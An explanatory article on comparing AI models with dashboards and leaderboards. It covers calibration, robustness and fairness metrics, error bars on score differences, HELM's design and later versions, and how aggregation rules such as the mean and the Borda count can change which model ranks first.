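# Comparing AI models side by side: dashboards, rankings and model selection

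## What a model comparison dashboard shows and how its columns are measured

A model comparison dashboard is a page, usually interactive, that compares several AI models on several measurements and usually ranks them. Companies use dashboards to choose models for their products, and researchers use them to follow progress. Public dashboards, called leaderboards, also influence which models people try. A dashboard is built on a score matrix, a table with one row for each model, or candidate, and one column for each task or metric. A metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs into a number, such as the share of questions it answers correctly.

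Sorting models by one column needs no further decisions, but ranking them by all the columns at once requires choosing an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the whole matrix of scores into one ranking. Two reasonable rules can put different models first. The ranking is also noisy, because a second test with fresh questions would give every model a slightly different score. Anyone choosing the top model needs to know what the columns measure and how large a gap between two scores must be before it reflects more than noise.

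### Tables, charts and diagnostic views

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) presents dhAIBench, a dashboard that helps linguists choose a language model for labelling texts. It holds 293 runs of 48 models on nine tasks and has the usual parts of a comparison dashboard. Visitors can sort the table by any column, plot cost per prediction against accuracy, compare models on a radar chart, or open a tree that groups models by how often their labels agree. They can also adjust the weights on a leaderboard. By default, the dashboard averages each model's results over the tasks that model has run, so a model that ran only two easy tasks can rank above one that attempted all nine. Visitors can avoid this by restricting the leaderboard to tasks that all the models have run.

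Diagnostic views add detail that an accuracy of 0.87 lacks, such as which answers were wrong and for whom. A reliability diagram plots how often a model is right against its confidence. A well-calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits the diagram to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. It includes one for every model it compares on the image benchmark ImageNet, because the diagram covers the whole range of confidence, while a summary metric gives only one number. A subgroup view splits a column by language, topic or demographic group.

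Another useful view lists the items on which two models disagree. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, LLM Comparator, which places models' outputs side by side for a person to read. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows the same information as a heatmap, with questions ordered from easiest to hardest down the side and models ordered by overall accuracy along the bottom. Models with similar overall accuracy succeed and fail on largely the same questions, which matters when telling two close scores apart.

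Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, examined 57 open-source evaluation harnesses, the programs that run models on test data and report the scores. Dashboards were the most common form of reporting, but only 45.6% of the harnesses could build one. Charts were available in 43.9%, and leaderboards and subgroup analysis in 40.4% each. Only five harnesses (8.8%) could raise an alert when a model's score had dropped since the last run. Almost all (96.5%) compute averages or similar summaries, but only 22.8% give any estimate of uncertainty. The sample favours popular projects, with at least 500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, so these figures are weak evidence about companies' private tools.

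The same study shows that a column may not measure what its heading describes. One image-segmentation metric in a Hugging Face library was labelled as overlap between predicted and true regions but computed recall (the share of the true region that the model found). It returned plausible numbers and no error message, and the mistake was found only when a user checked it against another implementation. In another case, the model Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on the question-answering test TriviaQA through one software backend and 0.070 through another.

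### Accuracy and calibration

Let $s_i$ be 1 if a model answers item $i$ correctly and 0 if not. Accuracy over $N$ items is the mean,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with a stated confidence of 0.9 and five with a stated confidence of 0.6. It gets three right in each group, so its accuracy is 0.6.

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. The five answers at 0.6 are well calibrated in this sense and the five at 0.9 are not. Expected calibration error, in the definition that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives for a yes-or-no prediction, is the average distance between the predicted probability and the true frequency among cases with that probability. Real test sets rarely contain many answers at exactly the same confidence, so evaluators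 group similar confidences into bins. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr| .$$

For the ten answers, the 0.9 bin contributes $0.5 \times |0.6 - 0.9| = 0.15$ and the 0.6 bin contributes nothing. The calibration error is 0.15, and lower is better.

Binning can hide calibration error, because opposite errors inside one bin cancel. For example, a bin from 0.8 to 1.0 might hold ten answers at confidence 0.82, all correct, and ten at 0.98, eight of them correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the measured error is zero. Splitting the bin in half raises the error to 0.18. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reviews a series of studies that found this binned estimate biased and very sensitive to the number of bins. Calibration errors from two sources that use different bins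 are therefore not comparable, even when both columns have the same name.

The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper by Brier, needs no bins. With $c_i$ as the stated confidence,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - s_i)^2 .$$

Each right answer given with 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The ten answers add up to 2.85, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.285.

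Calibration error and Brier score can rank the same two models differently. Suppose one model answers six of ten questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the four wrong answers. A second model gives its six right answers 0.9 and its four wrong ones 0.3. Its calibration error is worse, at 0.18, but its Brier score is better, at 0.042 against the first model's 0.24. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) explains that expected calibration error is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards a forecaster for giving its best probability for each case, and that a model can minimise it by always predicting the overall frequency. Anyone who plans to act on a model's confidence, for example by sending doubtful answers to a person, should check both columns.

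Accuracy cannot substitute for either of them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks were worse calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer classification errors. It also found that temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by one fitted constant, corrected most of the miscalibration. These results come from classifiers of the time and may not apply to a chatbot that states its confidence in words. Where they do apply, poor calibration is easier to fix than poor accuracy, which matters when choosing between models.

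### Accuracy under perturbation

Robustness is how well performance holds when somebody alters the inputs or takes them from a different source. A common test makes $K$ versions of every item, with typing errors, new wording or the answer options in another order, and scores each one. Writing $s_{ik}$ for the result on version $k$ of item $i$, the average case and the worst case are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} s_{ik}, \qquad \text{worst} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{k} s_{ik} .$$

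Worst-case accuracy counts an item as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly. If a test has four items in three versions each, and the model misses only the second version of one item and the third version of another, its average accuracy is 10/12, or 0.83, but its worst-case accuracy is 2/4, or 0.50. Some evaluators instead report the lowest accuracy on any single version of the whole test, a milder "worst case" that here is 0.75. Worst-case accuracy over items also falls as the number of versions, $K$, grows, because each added version is another chance to fail. Two columns of it are therefore comparable only if they use the same versions.

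Estimates of how much wording matters vary widely. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which accuracy varied by 76 points depending on formatting alone. It also cites work by Alzahrani and colleagues in which reordering the answer options moved models by up to eight places on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. In Messing's own MMLU run, accuracy varied much less, from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings. Even that 1.4-point spread is wider than many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

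### Fairness gaps

A fairness gap is the difference in some chosen metric between groups of people, and the choice of metric decides what counts as fair. One option asks for equal selection rates: the model should say yes equally often in each group. With $\hat{Y}=1$ for a yes and groups $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{selection gap} = \bigl|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid b)\bigr| .$$

The other asks for equal error rates. With $Y$ as the correct answer,

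$$\text{error gap}_y = \bigl|P(\hat{Y}\neq y \mid Y=y, a) - P(\hat{Y}\neq y \mid Y=y, b)\bigr| ,$$

computed once for people who should get a yes ($y=1$) and once for people who should get a no ($y=0$). Where a task has no yes and no, as with exam questions, evaluators compare overall error rates.

Suppose a model picks job applicants for interview from two groups of 100. The first group has 50 qualified applicants, and the model picks 45 of them plus 5 of the 50 unqualified. The second group has 20 qualified applicants, and the model picks 18 of them plus 8 of the 80 unqualified. In both groups it misses 10% of the qualified and wrongly picks 10% of the unqualified, so both error gaps are zero. But it picks 50% of the first group and 26% of the second, a selection gap of 0.24.

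If a share $q$ of a group is qualified, the model picks $0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$ of that group, so the selection gap is $0.8 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 0.24$. Whenever the groups differ in $q$ and the model beats chance, it cannot bring both the selection gap and the error-rate gap to zero. Supporters of equal selection rates can argue that the records of who is "qualified" may reflect past discrimination, in which case equal error rates only show that the model matches a biased label equally well for each group. A dashboard column headed "fairness" reflects a choice between these measures, so its heading should name the gap it reports.

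### Four candidates and Pareto dominance

In this invented example, four candidate models answer the same 1,000 items. Accuracy under perturbation is the average accuracy across perturbations, and the fairness gap is the difference in overall error rate between two groups of users.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy under perturbation | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
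| B | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.06 |

Higher is better in the two accuracy columns, and lower is better in the other two. Sorting by accuracy ranks the models A, B, C, D, so a reader who looks only at accuracy would choose A.

A model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. B dominates D because it is more accurate (0.86 against 0.83), better calibrated (0.04 against 0.05) and more robust (0.80 against 0.79), and it has a smaller fairness gap (0.05 against 0.06). C also dominates D, so D cannot rank first under any positive weights a buyer gives these four columns.

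None of the other three models dominates another. A is more accurate than B and C but worse on everything else, and B is more accurate than C but worse on the remaining columns. Only A's accuracy, which is 0.01 higher than B's, prevents B from dominating it. If that margin is noise and the two are equally accurate, B dominates A. Three of B's four margins over D are also only 0.01, so B dominates D in this table but only probably does in reality.

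### Standard errors and paired differences

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics for deciding whether a margin between models' scores is real. It assumes that the test items are a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items, and that the buyer cares about the score on the whole pool. The standard error is then the typical distance between the score on the test items and the score on the whole pool.

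For a single accuracy $p$ the derivation is short. Each $s_i$ is 0 or 1, so $s_i^2 = s_i$ and its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent items divides the variance by $n$, which gives

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The standard error of A's score is $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.13 / 1000} \approx 0.011$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 0.85 to 0.89, and B's score of 0.86 lies well inside it.

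If A and B had answered different sets of 1,000 items, the variances would add and the standard error of their difference would be 0.015. They answered the same items, however, and Miller recommends using that. Compare them item by item and let $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$. Both models are right on 820 items and both are wrong on 90, and all of these give $d_i = 0$. A alone is right on 50 items ($d_i = 1$) and B alone on 40 ($d_i = -1$). The mean of $d_i$ is $(50-40)/1000 = 0.010$. Its variance is the mean square minus the squared mean, $0.090 - 0.0001 = 0.0899$, and so

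$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0899}{1000}} \approx 0.0095 .$$

The paired difference is 0.010 with a standard error of 0.0095, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.009 to 0.029. Zero is well inside that interval, so the data do not settle which model is more accurate. The disagreement list supports the same conclusion. The two models differ on only 90 items, which split 50 to 40, and a fair coin tossed 90 times would quite often give a split at least that uneven.

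Miller also gives a formula for how many items a test needs to detect a true difference $\delta$. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the number is about $(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.0899/\delta^2$, or roughly 7,000 for $\delta = 0.01$. Miller's own worked example, which uses a difference of 0.03 and somewhat different assumptions, gives 969 items. This result is the basis for the advice that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions.

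Error bars can change which model appears better on a dashboard. In Miller's invented comparison, the model "Galleon" beats "Dreadnought" by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, with a standard error of 0.7. Dreadnought wins by 3.1 points on a coding test and 2.7 on a multilingual one, with standard errors of 2.1 and 1.7. Only Galleon's win is statistically significant, even though Dreadnought wins more tests and by wider margins.

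Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's accuracy. For A and B, these two errors are 0.0095 and 0.011. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, and averaging several answers removes part of that noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

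The figure of 0.0095 depends on conditions that real dashboards often don't meet. Items that come in groups, such as ten questions about one passage, are not independent. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Small tests are another problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals for one model's accuracy covered the truth only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. A model that gets all of 20 questions right receives a standard error of zero, even though its true accuracy is still uncertain. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or, for a single accuracy, the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well on small samples.

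The simple method is adequate for the accuracy column, which uses 1,000 items, but subgroup columns use fewer items. If the items in the example split evenly between two groups of users, each fairness gap has a standard error of about 0.02. In that case, A's gap of 0.09 is clearly real, but C's gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

Some readers care only about the questions in the benchmark, not a larger pool of questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all similar questions. NIST's *New Report* on that work notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer whose users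 will ask new questions needs generalized accuracy, which is what Miller's formulas address.

None of these calculations accounts for the choices evaluators make before scoring starts, such as which model to use as a judge. Messing found that when a language model did the grading, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been in applications to safety ratings and political ideology. In the safety data, the choice of judge was the largest source of variance, at 43.8%, and adding more test items does not reduce it. On MMLU, which is graded with an answer key, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. So 0.0095 is a reasonable error bar if A and B were tested on multiple-choice questions, but it is probably far too small if a third model graded their essays.

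## HELM: seven measurements for every language model

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) is the standard example of a dashboard with several metrics. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released it in November 2022. Most earlier benchmarks gave each task one score, usually accuracy, and tested properties such as toxicity on separate datasets. HELM measured seven properties on the same tasks, so readers could check whether a more accurate model was also, for example, better calibrated.

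HELM also filled gaps in earlier testing. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks. The original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no dataset in common. HELM ran 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions and raised average coverage to 96.0%. This took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours.

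OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first on accuracy, winning more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons, but newer models have long since replaced all 30 models in the ranking. The study's findings on how the seven metrics relate are still useful because they help dashboard builders decide which columns to include.

### The grid of scenarios and metrics

HELM calls each use case a scenario, defined by a task, a subject area and a language. It has 16 core scenarios, all in English, and 26 more that target particular skills and risks, such as reasoning or copying copyrighted text. To choose the metrics, the team listed the properties that AI conferences study and kept those they could measure without seeing inside a model or knowing how its developer built it. This ruled out privacy and interpretability, among others. The seven that remained were accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness,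 bias, toxicity and efficiency.

Sixteen scenarios and seven metrics make 112 cells, and HELM filled 98 of them, or 87.5%.

| Core scenarios | Accuracy | Calibration | Robustness | Fairness | Bias | Toxicity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, short answers (5) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Question answering, multiple choice (4) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
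| Information retrieval (2) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Summarisation (2) | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentiment, toxicity detection, other classification (3) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Most of the 14 gaps are cells where the metric doesn't apply. A model that only picks option A, B, C or D writes no text that could be toxic or biased. The team also doubted that scoring long summaries of altered news articles would be a valid test of robustness or fairness.

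Even a full column can mix different quantities. HELM uses "accuracy" to mean exact matches in classification, word overlap in question answering, and other scores for search results and summaries.

### How HELM measured calibration, robustness and fairness

To measure calibration, HELM used the probability that a model assigned to its own answer and computed expected calibration error with ten bins, each holding the same number of answers. It also reported accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest probability. This accuracy shows whether a model is more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, which can be true even when its probabilities are too high or too low.

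HELM measured robustness as worst-case accuracy over versions of each item that a program had changed slightly, for example by altering the capitalisation or adding common misspellings. Two scenarios, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and IMDB (film reviews to classify as positive or negative), also had a harder test. People had edited the items so that the correct answer changed, and a model that ignored the edit got the item wrong.

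HELM computed the fairness column the same way, but with different changes to the items. The program rewrote them in African American English or swapped terms for race and gender, and HELM again took the worst case. The column therefore shows accuracy, not the gap in accuracy between groups. A model that gets 40% of items right in every dialect would score 0.40. One that falls from 80% to 70% when the dialect changes would score 0.70, even though it is the one that treats the dialects differently.

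HELM came closer to measuring a fairness gap where a dataset had labels for groups of people. All the models predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in White English. Meta's OPT, the most accurate model on this dataset, had an error of 2.114 bits per byte on the African American English tweets and 1.506 on the White English tweets.

### Where accuracy tracks robustness and fairness

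Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated across models in every scenario. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to how they measured robustness and fairness. All three scores are accuracies, so a model that answers few questions correctly scores low on all three. The correlation between fairness and accuracy surprised them because several earlier studies had reported trade-offs between the two. However, those studies used different measures and kinds of model.

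In question answering, robustness and fairness scores were typically 5 to 10 points below ordinary accuracy. The ranking would hardly change if every model lost about the same amount, but some lost much more. On NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-highest accuracy, 72.6%, but a robustness score of 38.9%.

Smaller differences matter when the leading models are close together. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, text-davinci-002 scored 81.5% and Cohere's largest model 81.1%. With 1,000 items, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the two models were too close to tell apart on accuracy. Under the fairness changes, text-davinci-002 fell to 70.3% and Cohere's model to 66%. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this gap of about four points,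 which is probably more than noise.

The type of change also matters. GLM, from Tsinghua University, was the most accurate model on the film reviews. Automatic changes such as misspellings lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points, but it fell from 95.6% to 86.9% on the reviews that people had edited to reverse the verdict. A robustness column based only on automatic changes would have made GLM look more robust than it was.

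On CivilComments, where models flag toxic comments, OPT was about equally accurate on comments mentioning Black people (51.3%) and White people (50.8%). When the comments were altered with misspellings and similar changes, its worst-case accuracy dropped to 8.8% on the first group and 24.3% on the second. This difference needs caution because guessing achieves 50% on this task, and guesses that flip with every misspelling produce very low worst-case accuracy. It shows that OPT's guesses were less stable on comments mentioning Black people, which is a weaker finding than a loss of real skill.

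### Where calibration improves or worsens with accuracy

The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied by test. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, more accurate models were better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. But on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, more accurate models were worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. The two most accurate models on HellaSwag had errors of 0.286 and 0.341, so their confidence was off by roughly 30 percentage points on average.

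The second of those models, Cohere's, had an error of only 0.06 on NarrativeQA. A model's calibration can therefore vary between tasks, so a buyer needs to measure it on the intended one. Calibration error can also distinguish models with similar accuracy. On the film reviews, GLM and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, were both around 95% accurate, but GLM's calibration error was 0.18 and BLOOM's was 0.353.

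The relationship between accuracy and calibration error also depends on how the evaluator asks the questions. Liang and colleagues posed multiple-choice questions in three formats, including one that scores each answer option separately and one that lists all the options together, as an exam does. On HellaSwag, OPT scored 79.1% with separate options and 30.2% with the exam format. Accuracy and calibration error rose together across models, but for each of the six models in this experiment, the format that gave higher accuracy also gave lower calibration error. A correlation across models therefore doesn't predict what happens when someone improves one of them.

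The format could change which model scored higher. On OpenBookQA, one method of scoring each option separately gave OPT 58.6% and Anthropic's model 55.8%, while the exam format gave OPT 30.9% and Anthropic's model 69.6%. HELM made scores comparable by treating every model alike, but any common format would favour some models. If each model used its best format, Anthropic's model would lead by 11 points.

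### Why HELM has no universal single score

For each metric, HELM reported the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model won across the core scenarios. This gives one ranking for accuracy, another for robustness, and so on, but HELM didn't combine them into an overall ranking.

Liang and colleagues argue that no single way of combining the metrics could reflect everyone's values and circumstances. One model could in principle match or beat another in every cell of the grid, but with this many cells each model nearly always wins somewhere. Naming an overall winner then requires deciding which cells matter more. For example, a company that puts a model on mobile phones should give more weight to efficiency than one that runs it in a data centre.

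Anyone who combines bias and toxicity into an overall score has to decide how much of one offsets the other, and HELM's results for generated text show how much that decision can matter. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model, was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but one of the three least gender-biased. OpenAI's older davinci model was among the four most gender-biased but among the less toxic.

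The paper also acknowledges a drawback of leaving the choice to readers, who may find so many results hard to interpret or act on. It compares single scores to gross domestic product and calorie counts, which are crude but useful, and leaves the question of how to build one to later work. The paper makes a reasonable case against a universal score, but not against one that a buyer builds for a particular use. If a dashboard has no overall ranking, hurried readers may sort it by accuracy, which is itself a choice of weights.

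### When an extra column adds information

If robustness follows accuracy so closely, a dashboard might seem to need only one of them. Whether it does depends on how similar the candidates are. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy, $D$ the amount it loses when somebody alters the inputs, and $R = A - D$ its robustness score. If the losses are unrelated to accuracy, the covariance of $A$ and $R$ is $\sigma_A^2$ and the variance of $R$ is $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_D^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across models. The correlation is therefore

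$$\text{corr}(A, R) = \frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_D^2}} .$$

Suppose the accuracy that models lose when their inputs are perturbed has a standard deviation of 0.02 and is independent of their original accuracy. Across a wide field of models whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.15, accuracy and robustness have a correlation of 0.99, and the robustness column looks redundant. Among finalists whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.01, the same losses give a correlation of 0.45. HELM's 30 models were a wide field, ranging from hundreds of millions of parameters to hundreds of billions, so its strong correlations don't show that a buyer choosing between the top three could ignore robustness.

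Other benchmarks vary widely in how much their metrics agree. *HoloCosm* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings from 85 metrics in 15 benchmark configurations, including writing, document retrieval, driving and office tasks. It used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two metrics rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Many pairs of metrics correlated only weakly, and some correlated negatively. Only one of the six pairs in the driving benchmark Bench2Drive reached 0.85, the paper's threshold for a high correlation, and no pair reached it in LiveIdea-Full4, a test of generating scientific ideas.

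DeepResearch Bench, a test for AI agents that do research, is an exception. It scores agents on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, and also gives an overall score. All ten pairs of these five metrics correlate at 0.92 to 0.99. Some of that correlation is automatic because four of the pairs include the overall score, but sorting by any column would still give nearly the same ranking.

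Lin and colleagues also ran a more practical test of whether columns are redundant. Evaluators often save money by running only a subset of a benchmark's items, chosen to reproduce the full scores on one metric. They kept 20% of the items and checked how well these subsets reproduced the other metrics. Across the 15 configurations, five existing methods of choosing items did worse than random selection in 70.5% to 97.7% of these comparisons. But on DeepResearch Bench, two of the methods preserved the rankings on all five metrics, whichever metric was used to choose the items. Anyone who shortens a test therefore needs to check every metric the dashboard will still show.

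Low correlation with the other metrics doesn't by itself make a column useful. Toxicity in HELM had almost no correlation with the other metrics, mainly because nearly all the models produced very little toxic text on the core scenarios, so it gave a buyer little basis for choosing between them. A column of random numbers would also correlate weakly with everything. One check is to split the test items in half and compute the column on each half. If the two halves rank the models differently, the column's disagreement with accuracy may be mostly noise. Noise could explain some of the weak correlations in HoloCosm, since its smallest configurations have only 12 models or 78 items.

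High correlation causes a separate problem when a column is meant to show progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis of AI safety benchmarks across dozens of models, found that many of them correlate highly with general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing used in training. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. It proposes that safety research pursue goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

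When a safety score correlates highly with capability, a better score isn't evidence of any specific work on safety. The score may still be accurate, because more capable models may really make fewer harmful mistakes. For a buyer comparing two equally capable models, the most useful safety columns are those on which such models still differ.

### HELM Lite and the later leaderboards

About a year after the original release, CRFM replaced the large grid with a much smaller one. Liang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Lite*, describe a benchmark that covers only capabilities and gives each scenario one accuracy metric. It added medicine, law and translation, and dropped several parts of the original:

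- The robustness and fairness tests, because their results correlated well with accuracy.
- Calibration, because many newer models did not reveal their probabilities.
- Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, mostly for the same reason.
- The search task MS MARCO, because it was very expensive to run.
- Two of the three repeat runs, each of which had used different worked examples in the prompt.

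Dropping robustness and fairness makes sense for a public ranking of many unequal models, though it removes the column that separated text-davinci-002 from Cohere's model on HellaSwag. Losing calibration matters more, because a model's accuracy was a poor guide to its calibration. HELM dropped it because it lacked the access needed to measure it, not because the measurement wasn't useful.

Dropping the repeat runs made individual scores noisier. In the original study, changing the worked examples usually moved a model's accuracy by less than 0.03. But on NaturalQuestions with the source passage supplied, the median range was 0.17, and davinci's scores ranged from 0.376 to 0.636. HELM Lite kept that scenario but ran it only once, so small differences between models on it mean little. The team hoped the combined ranking would remain stable.

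HELM Lite also introduced the overall ranking that the original had avoided. It used mean win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over scenarios. The team preferred this to a plain average because the scenarios use different metrics and scales, but acknowledged that a model's score depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. GPT-4 came first. The newer GPT-4 Turbo ranked lower because it was worse at following instructions, and HELM Lite marked down correct answers in the wrong format. That penalty matters much more to a buyer whose software has to read the output than to one whose users are people.

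HELM Capabilities, released in March 2025, switched from mean win rate to mean score. A model's mean score stays the same when other models join or leave the leaderboard. The disadvantage, which the HELM Lite team had wanted to avoid, is that the average can combine metrics that don't measure the same thing. CRFM also ran a separate leaderboard, HELM Safety, so readers had to combine two tables to compare models on both capability and safety, whereas the original HELM had put accuracy and harms in one grid.

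Later leaderboards for particular uses kept the mean score. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) averages seven tests, including a safety test called AraTrust. A model could therefore make up for a poor safety result with better exam answers, and readers would notice only if they checked the individual test scores. The company Arabic.AI collaborated on the leaderboard, and its LLM-X model had the highest mean score and came first on six of the seven tests. CRFM publishes every prompt and response, so outsiders can check the scores. But CRFM left out models whose step-by-step "thinking" mode can't be switched off, so the ranking doesn't show that LLM-X was better than those models. The project's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists further versions for images, audio and medical tasks.

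HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will keep the software and leaderboards available as best they can, but won't add features to the software or evaluations to the leaderboards. The rankings therefore leave out models released since then, and buyers choosing among current models have to run the tests themselves. The software still allows this, but some tests may stop working as companies change their interfaces or retire models. The policy advises users to check that their tests work before relying on them.

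## One table of scores, several rankings: means, medians and win rates

Switching from mean win rate to mean score, as HELM did in 2025, can change which model ranks first even though every score stays the same. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has dealt with the same problem in elections since the eighteenth century. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theory to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. A task's ballot is its ranking of the models from highest score to lowest, and the aggregation rule is the method for counting the ballots.

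### Five aggregation rules

These rules cover most leaderboards:

- The arithmetic mean ranks models by their average score over the tasks.
- The median ranks them by their middle score, after sorting each model's scores from lowest to highest.
- Borda count gives a model one point for every rival it beats on a task and adds up the points. Among $n$ models, first place earns $n-1$ points and last place earns none.
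- Mean win rate, the rule HELM Lite used, averages the share of rivals beaten over the tasks.
- Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and puts the one that scores higher on more tasks above the other.

If no models tie, Borda count and mean win rate produce the same order. A model ranked $r$ out of $n$ on a task beats $n-r$ others, which gives it $n-r$ points and a win rate of $(n-r)/(n-1)$. Over $m$ tasks, its mean win rate is its total points divided by $m(n-1)$, which is the same for every model.

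The other rules can disagree with these two and with each other. Here are two invented models, unrelated to the four candidates in the first section:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Median | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 2 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1 |

B is first on the mean, and A is first under the other four rules. The mean reflects how far A falls behind on task 3, but A's median would still be 0.74 if A had scored zero on that task. Borda count, win rate and majority use only the order of the models on each task, so A's two wins by 0.02 count for more than B's single win by 0.20. Those two wins could easily be noise, because a score of 0.80 on a task with 250 questions has a standard error of 0.025.

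The mean has a different weakness. It depends on the scale of each task's metric, which is why HELM Lite avoided it. Suppose task 3 used a metric with scores a tenth as large, so that A scored 0.05 and B 0.07. A would then lead on the mean by 0.53 to 0.52, even though neither model had changed. Zhang and Hardt add that even on a common scale, some tasks are easier to improve on than others, and an average rewards progress on the easier ones more.

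### How other entrants can reverse two models

The example now includes two weaker models, C and D. They come last on the first two tasks and fall between B and A on the third. Borda points are in brackets.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Borda points | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 (3) | 0.74 (3) | 0.50 (0) | 6 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.78 (2) | 0.72 (2) | 0.70 (3) | 7 | 0.78 |
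| C | 0.60 (1) | 0.58 (1) | 0.65 (2) | 4 | 0.44 |
| D | 0.55 (0) | 0.52 (0) | 0.60 (1) | 1 | 0.11 |

With only A and B on the leaderboard, A had 2 points and B had 1. With the two newcomers added, B has 7 and A has 6, although neither newcomer is a serious contender and the scores of A and B haven't changed. Their means, medians and majority comparison are also unchanged.

The reversal has some justification. C and D scored between B and A on task 3 because the gap there is wide, and neither scored between them on the other tasks because those gaps are narrow. Adding C and D therefore made the Borda count reflect some of the information about margins that it discarded when only two models were entered. But how much it reflects depends on which models are entered, and a developer can influence that. Entering two slightly weaker copies of B instead would also put B first, because they would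 occupy the same positions as C and D.

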